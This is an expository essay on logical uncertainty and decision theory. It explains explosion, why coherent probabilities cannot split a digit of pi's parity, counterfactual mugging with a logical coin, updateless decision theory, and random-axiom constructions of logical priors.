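# Logical uncertainty about inconsistent mathematical theories, and how a decision agent should weight them

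## Theories, proofs and two kinds of uncertainty

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from things one already accepts. Someone who knows the definition of pi and a method for computing its digits can still be unsure whether the 10^100th decimal digit is even or odd, because nobody has the computing power to run the method that far. More thinking would remove this uncertainty without any new facts about the physical world. An agent with unlimited time to think would have no logical uncertainty, but *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (2015) cites Paul Christiano's remark that any realistic agent is uncertain about the logical consequences of its own beliefs, as well as about its surroundings and the future.

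Ordinary probability theory cannot represent this state of mind, and the difficulty grows when an agent has to act on it. One of the two answers about the digit contradicts arithmetic, so an agent that gives each answer half its confidence gives weight to an inconsistent mathematical theory. In some decision problems, the agent even seems to do better by keeping that weight after it has finished the calculation. The subject draws on some vocabulary from mathematical logic, probability theory and decision theory.

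### Proof, consistency and explosion

A *theory* is a set of axioms together with everything provable from them. A proof is a finite list of formulas in which each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule of inference, and a machine can check whether a list is a proof, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* explains. A theory refutes a sentence when it proves the sentence's negation. It is inconsistent if it both proves and refutes some sentence, and consistent otherwise. It is complete if it proves or refutes every sentence of its language, and incomplete otherwise.

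In classical logic, the ordinary logic of mathematics, an inconsistent theory proves every sentence in its language. Logicians call this *explosion*. Suppose a theory proves both φ and not-φ, and let ψ be any sentence. Since the theory proves φ, it also proves "φ or ψ", because an "or" statement needs only one true half. But not-φ rules out the first half, so the theory proves ψ. An inconsistent theory is therefore complete, but this completeness is useless because the theory proves every sentence along with its negation.

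The standard theory of the natural numbers is Peano arithmetic, or PA. It starts from seven simple axioms about counting up by one, adding and multiplying. These seven alone form a weaker theory called Robinson arithmetic, or Q. PA adds the principle of induction, as a separate axiom for each formula the principle could apply to. PA therefore has infinitely many axioms, though any single proof uses only finitely many.

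Kurt Gödel proved two theorems about theories of this kind. The first, in the form that J. Barkley Rosser gave it in 1936, is that every consistent theory is incomplete if a machine can recognise its axioms and the theory can carry out a certain amount of elementary arithmetic. The second is that no such theory can prove its own consistency (the standard proofs require slightly more arithmetic here). Both theorems concern what a particular theory can prove, rather than truths that nobody could ever prove. A sentence that one theory leaves open is provable in another theory that takes it as an axiom, and a mathematician may have a convincing argument for the consistency of PA that uses methods from outside PA. We assume that PA is consistent.

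An agent can test a theory by searching through all its proofs for a contradiction. If the theory is inconsistent, the search will eventually find one. If it is consistent, the search never ends, and no stage of it rules out a later contradiction. At any moment, then, the agent may hold inconsistent theories whose contradictions it has not yet found. A theory is *locally consistent*, relative to a stated bound, if it has no proof of a contradiction shorter than that bound.

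### One digit, two theories

Although PA is incomplete, it settles every digit of pi, however distant. A machine can work out, for each n, whether the nth digit is odd, and whenever a machine can decide membership in a set of numbers, there is a formula that PA proves for each member and refutes for each non-member (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The weaker theory Q does this too. *What If Turing Had Preceded Gödel?* (Oberhoff, 2024) describes PA as Turing complete, in the sense that it can represent every computable function. The proofs need no ingenuity, because an execution trace, a step-by-step record of the computation, already serves as a proof of its result, as *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) points out.

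Let T-even be PA plus the axiom that the 10^100th digit of pi is even, and let T-odd be PA plus the axiom that it is odd. One of the new axioms is already a theorem of PA, and the other contradicts a theorem of PA. Nobody knows which is which, but suppose for this example that the digit is odd. T-odd then proves exactly what PA proves. It is consistent and, by Gödel's first theorem, incomplete. T-even is inconsistent.

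The shortest proof of a contradiction in T-even may be extremely long. One such proof combines PA's proof that the digit is odd with the axiom that it is even, then adds a few lines. Nearly all of its length comes from PA's proof. If that proof is a trace of the calculation, it has at least one line for each step, and known methods would need more steps to reach the 10^100th digit than there are atoms in the observable universe. A much shorter proof may exist, but there is no obvious reason to expect one. Like PA, T-even proves that 2 + 2 = 4, that there are infinitely many primes, and what the first million digits of pi are, and a mathematician who worked in it for a lifetime would probably notice nothing wrong.

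### Why coherent probabilities cannot express the ignorance

Before anyone has computed the digit, the usual answer is that an agent should give each of the ten possible values a probability of about one tenth, which makes one half for odd (Yuan 2016, *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, a post on a mathematics blog). This is the natural answer even though the digit is not random and nobody has proved that the digits of pi are evenly distributed. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, list among the marks of a good reasoner that, when it has nothing better to go on, its confidence in a claim matches the rate at which similar claims are true. They would distrust the methods of anyone who was almost sure, for no reason, that this digit is a 9.

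The trouble starts with the conditions that probabilities normally have to meet. Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, define a probability on sentences as a function μ that gives every sentence a non-negative number, subject to two rules:

1. If φ is valid, meaning true under every interpretation of the language, then μ(φ) = 1.
2. If φ and ψ are incompatible, meaning that "not both φ and ψ" is valid, then μ(φ or ψ) = μ(φ) + μ(ψ).

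An assignment that obeys both rules is *coherent*. In a coherent assignment, μ(not-φ) = 1 − μ(φ), because φ and not-φ are incompatible and "φ or not-φ" is valid. It also follows that no sentence is more probable than one it implies. If φ implies ψ, then φ is incompatible with not-ψ, so the probability of "φ or not-ψ" is μ(φ) + 1 − μ(ψ). This cannot exceed 1, so μ(φ) ≤ μ(ψ).

Suppose an agent with coherent probabilities gives each axiom of PA probability 1. PA's proof that the digit is odd uses finitely many axioms. Call their conjunction C. A conjunction of finitely many certain sentences is certain, so μ(C) = 1. Because C implies that the digit is odd, μ(odd) ≥ μ(C) = 1, and so μ(even) = 0. This holds even if nobody has found the proof. If the digit were even, μ(even) would be 1 and μ(odd) would be 0, so the agent could not assign probability one half in either case.

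Garrabrant and colleagues make the same point in *Logical Induction* with the 87,653rd digit of pi. If that digit is in fact a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, so a perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure of the digit as of the sum. They trace recognition of the problem to a 1950 work by Good.

Doubting the axioms a little would not make enough room for the agent's ignorance about the digit. Since μ(odd) ≥ μ(C), the probability of "even" can be no larger than the probability that C is false. An agent that gives "even" probability one half must therefore give at least one half to the failure of some axiom in C. Because the axioms of Q are enough to settle the digit, the agent would have to give probability at most one half to the elementary rules for adding and multiplying all being true.

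According to a theorem that Yuan credits to Gaifman, every coherent assignment that is certain of a theory corresponds to a probability measure on that theory's models, which are the structures in which all its axioms hold. For PA, such an assignment expresses uncertainty about which model is the true system of natural numbers. The digit is odd in every one of those models. T-even has no models, so it gets no probability. A coherent agent that is certain of PA may therefore give probability one half to "PA is consistent", which PA neither proves nor refutes, but it cannot give one half to the digit being even. Most mathematicians would doubt the digit's parity rather than PA's consistency.

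Coherence is better understood as describing the beliefs a reasoner would reach after thinking forever. Garrabrant and colleagues read it that way in *Inductive Coherence*, and add that no computable distribution can be coherent over a theory like PA. One way to relax the rules in the meantime, which *Logical Induction* cites from work by Hacking and by Christiano, is to require μ(φ) ≤ μ(ψ) only once the agent has proved that φ implies ψ. This rule lets an agent give the digit a probability of one half, but it also allows 0.99, because it doesn't constrain the probability before the proof arrives, which is when the agent needs guidance.

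### The trouble with weighting whole theories

A more direct approach is for the agent to put half its weight on T-even and half on T-odd, and reason inside each. *Logical Uncertainty*, an entry in the wiki of LessWrong, an internet forum where much of this work first appeared, describes a naive bettor who does this when considering a wager on the digit. The wrong parity implies everything, including that the bettor will win $1 billion. At a weight of one half, that prospect alone is worth $500 million, so the bettor should be willing to pay that much to enter the bet. The wiki stops there, but the wrong parity also implies that the bettor will *lose* $1 billion, so the method can justify any price at all.

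Two theories are logically equivalent if each proves all the axioms of the other. By explosion, an inconsistent theory proves every sentence, so all inconsistent theories in a given language are equivalent. T-even is therefore equivalent to PA plus the axiom 0 = 1, even though the second theory yields a contradiction at once and no one will live to see one derived from T-even. An agent that has not computed the digit has good reason to take T-even seriously and no reason to take the other theory seriously. But if it follows the usual rule of treating logically equivalent things equally, it cannot weight them differently.

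An agent needs some measure finer than classical equivalence to separate the two theories. Vladimir Slepnev records one attempt in *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit). He considers theories that are complete but possibly inconsistent, and grades each by its "quality", the probability that it passes a randomly chosen check of local consistency. A consistent theory passes every check, so it has quality 1. A theory with few and remote faults would come close to 1, so in a sense it is nearly sound. A single statement gets the quality of the best theory that contains it. Slepnev reports that this works well enough except for claims about what an agent would have done if a digit of pi had been different.

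Another response is to assign probabilities only to single sentences, not to theories, and to treat two sentences as equivalent only once the agent has proved that they are. An agent has proved only finitely many equivalences at any time, so it never has to treat all falsehoods as equivalent. This avoids the problem for beliefs, but I doubt that it does for decisions.

An agent that asks what would happen if the digit were even has to reason from "the digit is even" and the rest of its arithmetic, which together are T-even.

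### The digit and the photon

A half-silvered mirror reflects half of the light that hits it and lets the other half through. When a single photon is sent at the mirror, someone who has not looked at the detectors gives each outcome a probability of one half, the same as for the digit. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, both outcomes occur, in different branches of the world, and the observer does not know which branch they are in. This is *indexical uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about where or when one is in a known world, or which copy one is. It can also arise without quantum mechanics, as when a person wakes up unsure whether it is Monday or Tuesday.

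The digit is odd in every branch. An agent that gives "even" a probability of one half is not expressing uncertainty about which of several real situations it is in, because the digit is even in none of them. The two kinds of uncertainty are also resolved differently. The observer has to look to learn which way the photon went, because thought alone can't reveal it. An agent could work out the digit just by thinking, or ask someone who already has.

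In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant and colleagues draw a similar distinction between logical uncertainty and *empirical* uncertainty, which is uncertainty about how the world is. Someone who knows a computer's program may be empirically uncertain of its output because an unseen coin toss fixed the input, or logically uncertain because they have not had time to work out what the program does. On an interpretation of quantum mechanics without branches, the photon resembles the coin toss. With or without branches, "reflected" and "transmitted" each belong to a consistent account of the world, so a coherent assignment can give each a probability of one half, which it cannot do for the parity of the digit. Researchers disagree about whether a decision-maker should nonetheless treat the digit and the photon alike.

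### Updateless decision theory in outline

The decision theory that connects these topics treats the agent as a program inside a larger program. Slepnev gives a minimal version in *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010). The agent is a program A that returns a number representing an action. The world is a program U that runs A and returns the utility of the outcome. A's task is to return the action that maximizes U's result.

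Vladimir Nesov discusses an odd feature of this task in *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010). Neither program has a free parameter, so the result of each is already fixed, as the digit of pi is. Suppose that A returns 1. To compare its options, A must still consider what U would return if A returned 2. But PA proves the result of every computation that finishes, so PA plus the axiom "A returns 2" is inconsistent, for the same reason that T-even is. Even an agent with no interest in pi therefore encounters inconsistent theories when it considers an action that it will not take.

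Wei Dai had set out the general scheme a year earlier in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), and it later took the name *updateless decision theory*, or UDT. The agent may be unsure which program the world is, so it cares about a whole list of world programs and gives them weights. It also receives an input, which represents its memories and observations. What it chooses, in the later form of the theory, is a policy: a rule that assigns an output to every input it might receive. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the calculation as follows, with a small u here for the agent's utility, to keep it apart from the world program U:

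EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · u(E)

Here f is a policy, and the sum runs over every way E the world programs might unfold. M(f, E) is the probability of E supposing the agent follows f, and u(E) is how much the agent values E. The agent finds the policy f* with the highest total. When it receives an input X, it returns whatever f* assigns to X. The choice of f* does not depend on X.

Older decision theories pick the best action given the agent's present beliefs, while updateless decision theory (UDT) picks the best policy given the beliefs the agent started with. LessWrong's wiki entry *Updateless Decision Theory* gives an example in which Alice threatens to hunt Bob down and beat him up if he steals from her, and Bob steals a small amount. Under causal decision theory, which judges an act by its effects, she should let the matter go, since revenge has downsides for her and the theft has already happened.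 Under UDT, she would also consider that a policy of carrying out threats might have kept Bob from stealing.

Ignoring new evidence in this way often leads to the same answers as updating on it, though it sounds reckless. *Towards a New Decision Theory* describes an urn with five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent must state the probability that the next ball is red, and it earns a score for accuracy. The policy with the best average score over all possible orders of drawing is to state the number of red balls left divided by the number of balls left, which is 1/2 at the start and 4/9 if the first ball was red. A Bayesian who updated after each draw would give the same answers, but the agent could have fixed this policy before the first draw.

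M contains all the agent's uncertainty, including its logical uncertainty. Wei Dai assumed that the agent has a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that supplies the probabilities for the logical part, but he did not say how to compute them. He called the handling of mathematical uncertainty an open problem and described the use of expected utility for it as a temporary placeholder. Any method for computing these probabilities will include a *logical prior*, a set of weights over mathematical sentences or theories that the agent fixes before it does the relevant calculations.

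An agent can act on commitments that its earlier self would have made given its beliefs about the world. *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* points out that doing the same with the earlier self's beliefs about logic is a further leap. When an agent has seen the photon reflected and still counts the branch where it passed through, that branch at least exists if the many-worlds interpretation is right. But an agent that has calculated the digit and knows it is odd would still choose its policy using weights that give T-even one half.

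## A counterfactual bet on a digit of pi

In one decision problem, the weight an agent gives T-even affects how much money it can expect to get. Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) poses the problem with a coin. A highly reliable predictor, known in the literature as Omega, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if Omega predicts that the agent would have paid after tails. The agent learns all this only after the coin has landed tails.

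According to LessWrong's wiki entry on the problem, people generally agree that an agent that could commit itself before the toss should commit to paying, but they disagree about an agent that made no commitment. Under causal decision theory, that agent should refuse, because paying can't change how the coin landed. According to the entry, it should also refuse under evidential decision theory, which judges an act by what it is evidence for. Under UDT, it should pay.

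Later that year, Nesov replaced the coin with a digit of pi in *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*. If the 10^100th digit is odd, the predictor asks for $100. If it is even, the predictor pays $10,000 to an agent that would have paid in the odd case. When the agent was designed, it couldn't calculate the digit, but it can by the time the predictor arrives. (No physical computer could calculate the 10^100th digit, but the bet works with any digit that the agent can't calculate at first and can later.) The digit is odd, so the predictor asks for the $100.

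Let w be the agent's weight on T-even. Refusing is worth nothing in either case, and a policy of paying is worth

10,000w − 100(1 − w) = 10,100w − 100 dollars.

At equal weights, the expected value of paying is $4,950. Once the agent has proved that the digit is odd and set w to zero, paying loses $100. Paying and refusing break even at w = 100/10,100, or about 1%. Ordinary doubt about one's own arithmetic is far too small to reach that threshold. An agent that puts the chance of a calculation error at one in a million will refuse, so an agent that pays must be giving T-even weight for some other reason.

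The stakes in this bet are so lopsided that any weight of 1% or more gives the same answer. *The many counterfactuals of counterfactual mugging* uses closer stakes. Its predictor calculates the first digit of a tower of five 2s (2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, and so on), then asks for $10 if the digit is even and pays $9 if it is odd. The digit is 2. At equal weights, paying would lose 50 cents on average, but the leading digits of such numbers tend to follow Benford's law, under which small digits are more common and an odd digit has a probability of 60.89%. With that weight, paying gains about $1.57 on average. The post points out that the agent can't get the weight from either case, since the digit is simply even in one and odd in the other. The agent has to ask what it would have believed if it had not known the digit.

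*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes an equivalent problem in a card game, which may seem less contrived than a reliable predictor. Alice draws a card that is either high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. The scoring rewards Bob for honesty, and he is good at reasoning about Alice. If she has a low card, she can show it and lose nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose $1 whenever she draws one, for an average loss of 50 cents. If she never shows her card, Bob says one half and she loses 25 cents each time. To get the lower average loss, she has to hide a card she can see is low, even though hiding it would only have helped her if she had drawn a high one.

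### Paperclips and staples

Wei Dai's *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (2012) describes two agents, one that wants to maximize paperclips and one that wants to maximize staples. Omega calculates the millionth digit of pi and uses it to decide what the universe can produce and which agent controls the universe.

| Digit | In control | The universe can produce |
|---|---|---|
| Odd (the actual case) | Paperclip maximizer | 10^10 paperclips or 10^20 staples |
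| Even | Staple maximizer | 10^20 paperclips or 10^10 staples |

The paperclip maximizer checks the calculation and confirms that the digit is odd. The staple maximizer then asks it to hand over the universe. It argues that before either knew the digit, both would have agreed that whoever got control would give it to the other. That deal would have given the paperclip maximizer a one-half chance of 10^20 paperclips instead of a one-half chance of 10^10.

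Dai found both answers uncomfortable. If the staple maximizer is right, agents should honour deals they would have made if they hadn't known certain facts, and it isn't clear where this stops, or whether those facts could include 1 + 1 = 2. If the staple maximizer is wrong, perhaps the two agents should have refused the deal even before they knew the digit, although it looked good to both of them.

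His practical example was two people building an AI together who want different things from it. They can fix the weights on their goals now, or let the AI set those weights later, when it has more information. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) raises a related concern about waiting, since some deals benefit both sides only while they share the same uncertainty.

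Nesov at first thought that the paperclip maximizer should keep the whole universe, because both agents can calculate the digit and so know that the staple maximizer has nothing to offer. Dai replied with a case in which Omega explains the set-up before the paperclip maximizer can calculate the digit, and offers to replace it with an agent that will hand over control. At even odds, it should accept. Nesov then said that he no longer knew the right answer. While both agents are ignorant of the digit, each expects the swap to produce 5 × 10^19 of the paperclips or staples it wants. Once they know the digit, the agent in control does better by keeping the universe, which gives it 10^10 and the other agent nothing. Whichever parity they learn, both agents then expect less than they did from the swap.

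Vladimir Slepnev's version removes the second agent. He posted *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* a week after Dai's problem, describing that problem as apparently equivalent to counterfactual mugging with a logical coin. In Dai's problem, the paperclip maximizer loses 10^10 paperclips by handing over control if the digit is odd. If the digit is even, it gains 10^20 by being an agent that would hand over control, provided the staple maximizer reciprocates. Slepnev's bet on the digit replaces the staple maximizer with a predictor that rewards agents who would have paid, and the paperclips with dollars. This avoids the question of whether the other party would keep its side of the deal. The break-even weight on T-even is even smaller in Dai's problem, at about one in ten billion.

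### The stupid agent and the smart agent

*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* describes the conflict using two agents. A "stupid" agent cannot calculate the digit, and should agree to pay. A "smart" agent finds the digit as obvious as 1 = 1, and should refuse, because it can see that paying would only cost it $100. The trouble comes when the stupid agent has to write the smart agent's program. Slepnev had set out the argument in a comment on Dai's problem:

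1. An agent with a good decision theory does what it would have committed itself to do in advance.
2. Making a commitment is like writing a successor program.
3. Suppose the successor will face the bet, with enough computing power to calculate the digit, and its author will receive the winnings. The author has only one thing to decide, which is whether the successor pays when asked.
4. Choosing a successor that pays is the same as accepting a gamble that wins $10,000 if the digit is even and loses $100 if it is odd.
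5. An author that gives each parity one half will accept this gamble. Its successor will therefore pay, even after calculating that the digit is odd.

A smart agent's stupid author would not have built it to refuse. Slepnev calls a refusing agent reflectively inconsistent, meaning that an earlier version of the agent would have wanted to change it.

Nesov questioned the third step. The successor can calculate the digit, so the author could tell it to pay or refuse depending on whether the digit is odd or even. Another commenter pointed out that this makes no difference, because the predictor asks for money only if the digit is odd, so an instruction about what to do when asked already covers only the odd case.

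The author would still want its successor to do arithmetic. Suppose someone offers the successor an ordinary bet on the same terms, in which it wins $10,000 if the digit is even and loses $100 if it is odd. It should calculate the digit first and accept only if the digit is even. By the author's weights, this is worth $5,000, compared with $4,950 for accepting blindly. In the counterfactual bet, a successor that calculates the digit and refuses to pay when it is odd earns nothing in either case. The *Notes* therefore call for an agent that calculates the digit in an ordinary bet but pays regardless of it in the counterfactual one.

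Besides assigning a probability of one half, such an agent must reason inside T-even to work out what the predictor would do if the digit were even. Otherwise it would see no value in paying. Slepnev therefore suggested that a logical prior might be a probability distribution over inconsistent theories that the agent's creators did not yet know to be inconsistent.

The creators' ignorance limits which theories get weight. They can refute PA plus 0 = 1 in a line, so they would give that theory no weight. This is one possible answer to Dai's question about where to stop. A commenter on his problem similarly suggested that an AI may remain unsure of the millionth digit if its programmer was unsure of it, but not of the first. For the successor, though, the millionth digit may be just as obvious as the first. Slepnev acknowledged that, from the successor's point of view, the predictor seems to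 be asking for money because 2 + 2 = 4. Whether the successor should still honour its creators' weights is a separate dispute, which arises only if the bet makes sense.

### What the predictor has to predict

The commenter jacobt argued that the bet is not well defined once the agent can check the digit. If the digit is even, the predictor must work out what the agent would have done if the digit had been odd and the agent had checked it. But an agent that checks correctly will find that the digit is even. Slepnev accepted the point and said that stating the problem now looked about as hard as solving it.

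*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) expresses the same doubt about logical counterfactuals in general, which are statements about what would hold if a false mathematical claim were true. It leaves open whether it is meaningful to ask which laws of logic fail when someone supposes a contradiction, and what else changes as a result. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) is more hopeful. It notes that mathematicians reason comfortably about the twin prime conjecture being false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. But those mathematicians do not know which one is the contradiction, while the smart agent knows the digit, so their situation is closer to the stupid agent's than to the smart one's.

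Nesov had proposed a definition of the counterfactual in 2009. The agent's program contains a procedure that calculates the digit and tests whether it is odd. The predictor replaces the result of this test with "true" and runs the altered program. This involves no contradiction, since the altered program is just a different program. It is harder to say which part to alter, because the test might be scattered through obscure code, or the agent's knowledge of the digit might be connected to much else that it knows. Dai asked what the predictor should do if the bet were about whether 0 is odd. He concluded that there is no objective answer even for a digit of pi, because the result depends on how the predictor alters the program. An agent that knew the predictor's method could rewrite itself to get the profitable answer, whatever decision theory it started with.

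Dai contrasted this with the easier question of what the agent would do if someone *told* it that the digit was odd. To answer this, the predictor only has to run the agent on that input. Chris Leong defends this reading in *Applying the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma to Logical Uncertainty* (2020). He notes that an agent can receive an input that describes an impossible situation, and that UDT already treats a policy as a rule from inputs to outputs.

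This reading makes the bet well defined, but it also lets an agent that can calculate the digit avoid the real payment. The agent compares what it hears with its own calculation. If it hears "odd" and calculates "odd", it refuses to pay. If it hears "odd" and calculates "even", it must be inside the predictor's simulation, so it pays. This policy loses nothing when the digit is odd and collects $10,000 when it is even. At equal weights it is worth $5,000, which is better than always paying. The agent can also drop T-even as soon as it has refuted that theory.

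The conflict returns if the predictor makes its forecast before calculating the digit. It can then estimate how likely the agent is to pay if the digit is odd, just as it could with a coin, without assuming anything it knows is false. An agent with the two-part policy would refuse because its calculation would match what it had heard, so the predictor expects a refusal and offers no prize. A comment on Leong's post gives the card game the same structure by having a pseudorandom generator, a fixed calculation whose results look random, deal Alice's card. Neither player can predict the result, so Bob can reason normally about what Alice does with each card. Alice still has to hide a low card, even though it could never have been high. These versions address jacobt's objection, and the agent still has a reason to keep weight on T-even.

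The agent also needs some reason to think that the digit is hard to calculate. A comment on Abram Demski's *Two Types of Updatelessness* makes this precise with proofs of three lengths. The agent searches for short proofs, the predictor uses medium ones, which are enough to simulate the agent, and settling the digit takes a long one. The agent rates each action by adding up its results for the two parities, and it finds a short proof that paying gives −100 + 10,000 = $9,900. Refusing could do better only if the predictor rewarded an agent that refuses. It would do so only if it had a medium proof that the agent pays if the digit is odd. Since it can also prove that the agent refuses, it would then have a medium proof that the digit isn't odd. This contradicts the assumption that settling the digit takes a long proof, so refusing can't do better and the agent pays.

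The weakness in this model is that the agent does not know that the digit is hard. For all it knows, there is a medium proof that the digit is even. The predictor could then prove "if the digit is odd, the agent pays" about every agent, because the condition is false, and it would reward them all. The agent pays only because it cannot work out what would happen if it refused. Another participant replied that an agent could guess that a digit is hard, from experience or from the assumptions cryptographers rely on. That seems right, but the agent then needs probabilities for the digit's difficulty as well as its parity.

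### Why the predictor chose this digit

Commenters objected to both Nesov's and Slepnev's versions that a predictor that wanted $100 could look through the digits of pi until it found an odd one. The predictor's motives don't affect the result of a coin toss, but they could affect which digit it chooses, since it may already know the digits. Nesov replied by stipulating that the predictor offers the bet regardless of what the digit is. Without that stipulation, the objection is fair. In the discussion of *Two Types of Updatelessness*, one participant argues that an agent should not pay a predictor that searches for complicated false statements, even if the agent could not have recognised them as false.

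At these stakes, though, the agent would refuse only if it were very suspicious. Let q be the agent's initial probability that the predictor deliberately chose an odd digit, and suppose the agent otherwise gives each parity a probability of one half. Its weight on "even" is then (1 − q)/2, which is below the break-even point only when q is above about 98%.

A fair choice of digit creates a different problem for Slepnev's argument. About half the positions hold even digits, so if a physical coin or die had picked the position, an agent that always pays would really collect $10,000 about half the time. Ordinary uncertainty about which position came up would be enough to justify paying, without any use of T-even. One commenter defended the swap in Dai's problem this way, arguing that across many universes the two maximizers would be in each role about equally often.

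Nesov objected that this replaces one bet with many. In each bet where the predictor asks for money, an agent that keeps its money does best, and a bet on some other digit is a different problem. Slepnev asked what happens if the agent cares about a single world program, in which the predictor uses one fixed digit that was not chosen at random. His critic asked where that program came from. For an author deciding what successor to build, the answer matters only because it sets the probability of "even". But the exchange narrows the case for weighting T-even, since the agent needs that weight only when no random choice of digit can serve the same purpose.

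### Caring about sentences

Slepnev's post describes a logical prior as its creator's "degrees of caring" about mathematical statements. One commenter called this a type error, because a statement is a description and an agent should care about the thing described. An agent could sensibly care about many abstract structures and use statements to pick them out, but its weights would then apply to the structures. This is a serious problem for T-even, which has no models and so gives such an agent no structure to care about.

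The objection works against Slepnev's wording, but his argument about the successor doesn't depend on that wording. The stupid agent cares only about money that it may really receive. It assigns T-even a probability of one half because it doesn't know the digit, and it wants a successor that pays because it would take the same gamble itself.

Leong tries to address the smart agent's case directly, with a bet in which the predictor asks for $100 whatever the parity, then pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid had the parity been different. An agent that always pays gains $9,900, and one that never pays gains nothing, even though the digit is odd in both cases. Leong concludes that an agent should pay here, and so should also pay in the original bet.

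Demski explains why the second step doesn't follow. In some problems, including Leong's bet, an agent does better in its actual situation by ignoring what it has learned. In counterfactual mugging, the gain goes to a possible self that the agent no longer believes in, and the size of the gain depends entirely on the prior. A smart agent that cares only about what exists can therefore pay in Leong's bet and refuse in counterfactual mugging, unless it has some reason to act on the weights of the agent that built it.

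## Building a theory by adding axioms at random

Slepnev suggested that a logical prior might be a probability distribution over theories that the agent's creators had not yet refuted. Nobody had such a distribution, but Benja Fallenstein and Paul Christiano knew how to build one over consistent theories, and participants at a MIRI workshop in September 2013 tried to adapt it. As *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* describes it, the construction starts from the empty theory, which has no axioms, and takes every sentence of the language in turn:

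1. If the current theory already proves the sentence or its negation, leave the theory as it is.
2. If it proves neither, choose at random whether to add the sentence or its negation as a new axiom.

Suppose we make each choice by flipping a fair coin. The finished theory is consistent and complete, and the probability of a sentence is the chance that this theory contains it.

Every consistent theory with finitely many axioms gets positive weight in this way. Its axioms can be joined into one sentence C, which is the nth sentence on the list for some n. Because C is consistent, it has a model, and at each toss before C comes up, one of the two outcomes agrees with that model. If every toss goes that way, the growing theory remains true in the model and never refutes C, so C can be added. This takes at most n tosses, including the one for C, so C is added with probability at least 1/2^n.

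PA has infinitely many axioms, so this argument does not cover it, and the *Notes* leave the extension to the reader. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* presents a later modification by Fallenstein, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant that draws computer programs instead of sentences. A program can print an infinite list of axioms, so a single draw can add all of PA's axioms.

Hutter and colleagues use the name "strong Cournot principle" for the requirement that every sentence with a model get positive probability. They justify it by pointing out that no evidence can raise a probability of zero. They also show that it conflicts with the Gaifman condition, which requires the probability of a general claim to equal the limit, as n grows, of the probability that its first n instances all hold. An example is Con(PA), the sentence of arithmetic that expresses PA's consistency as the claim that no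 number encodes a proof of a contradiction in PA. The weak theory Q proves this for each particular number, so all the instances are certain given Q. But Q plus the negation of Con(PA) is consistent and has finitely many axioms, so the strong Cournot principle gives it positive probability. The probability of Con(PA) given Q therefore stays below 1, however many instances the agent has checked.

T-even gets no weight. Once the growing theory contains the axioms of Q, it determines the digit, so no coin is tossed. If the process reaches "the digit is even" earlier, the coin toss might add it to the theory, but the process will then have to reject at least one axiom of Q.

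### Order and length

The probabilities depend on the order of the list. Let p and q be two unrelated sentences. If p and q come first, each gets a toss, and "p and q" has a probability of 1/4. If "p and q" comes first, it gets its own toss and has a probability of 1/2. Half the time it comes out true, which makes both p and q true. The other half of the time, p gets a toss, and q gets one only if p comes out false, because p and q can't both be true. p therefore has a probability of 3/4 and q has a probability of 5/8, even though they differ only in their places on the list.

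The coin's bias is another free choice. *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* describes a general procedure that starts with any coherent distribution P and adds each sentence with the probability P assigns it conditional on the theory so far. The finished theory then contains any given sentence φ with probability P(φ). Since any coherent distribution can arise this way, adding axioms one by one does not by itself determine what the probabilities should be.

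Demski's version replaces the fixed list with a random one. He posted an early form of the idea, *prior over assertions*, to a mailing list in 2009 and published it as *Logical Prior Probability* in 2012. A simple grammar generates sentences by choosing each symbol with a fixed probability, which makes short sentences more common. The process draws sentences one at a time, forever, and keeps each one unless it contradicts those already kept. The probability of a sentence is the chance that the process ever keeps it.

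Demski proves that these probabilities are coherent. A provable sentence never contradicts anything the process has kept, so the process will eventually draw and keep it, which gives it probability 1. If φ implies ψ and the process has kept φ, it will reject anything that contradicts ψ and eventually draw and keep ψ too, so ψ is at least as probable as φ.

Whichever of a sentence and its negation the process draws first excludes the other, so no coin flip is needed to choose between them. *Top-Down and Bottom-Up Logical Probabilities* gives the example of three sentences of which exactly one must be true. The first one drawn is accepted and rules out the other two, so shorter sentences get higher probabilities because the grammar produces them more often. The sentences stating the ten possible values of a digit of pi are about equally long, so an agent that could not yet calculate the digit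 would give each a probability of about one tenth.

Hahn (2013), in *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics*, describes another problem with the preference for short sentences, which Christiano raised. Let φ be a new symbol that no axiom constrains, so that each statement φ(0), φ(1), and so on has a probability of one half. Suppose the agent then learns that exactly 90% of these statements, for numbers up to 10^100, are true. It ought to give each of them a probability of about 0.9. But the process gives even odds to each statement it draws until it has drawn about 2 × 10^99 of them. About half of those are false, which is all that the 90% figure allows, so it makes the rest true. Because the process tends to draw short sentences first, the probability of φ(0) stays near one half, as does that of φ(n) for any enormous n that has a short formula.

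Hahn's estimate concerns runs that settle the statements one at a time. A run might instead draw a general rule, such as that φ(n) is false exactly when n is divisible by 10, and would then follow it. Still, the flaw could cost an agent money. In the bet on a tower of five 2s, paying was worthwhile only because Benford's law favours odd first digits. The tower has a very short formula, and if the prior treats it like φ(0), the probability of an odd first digit stays near one half and the agent refuses the bet.

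### A test that no algorithm can carry out

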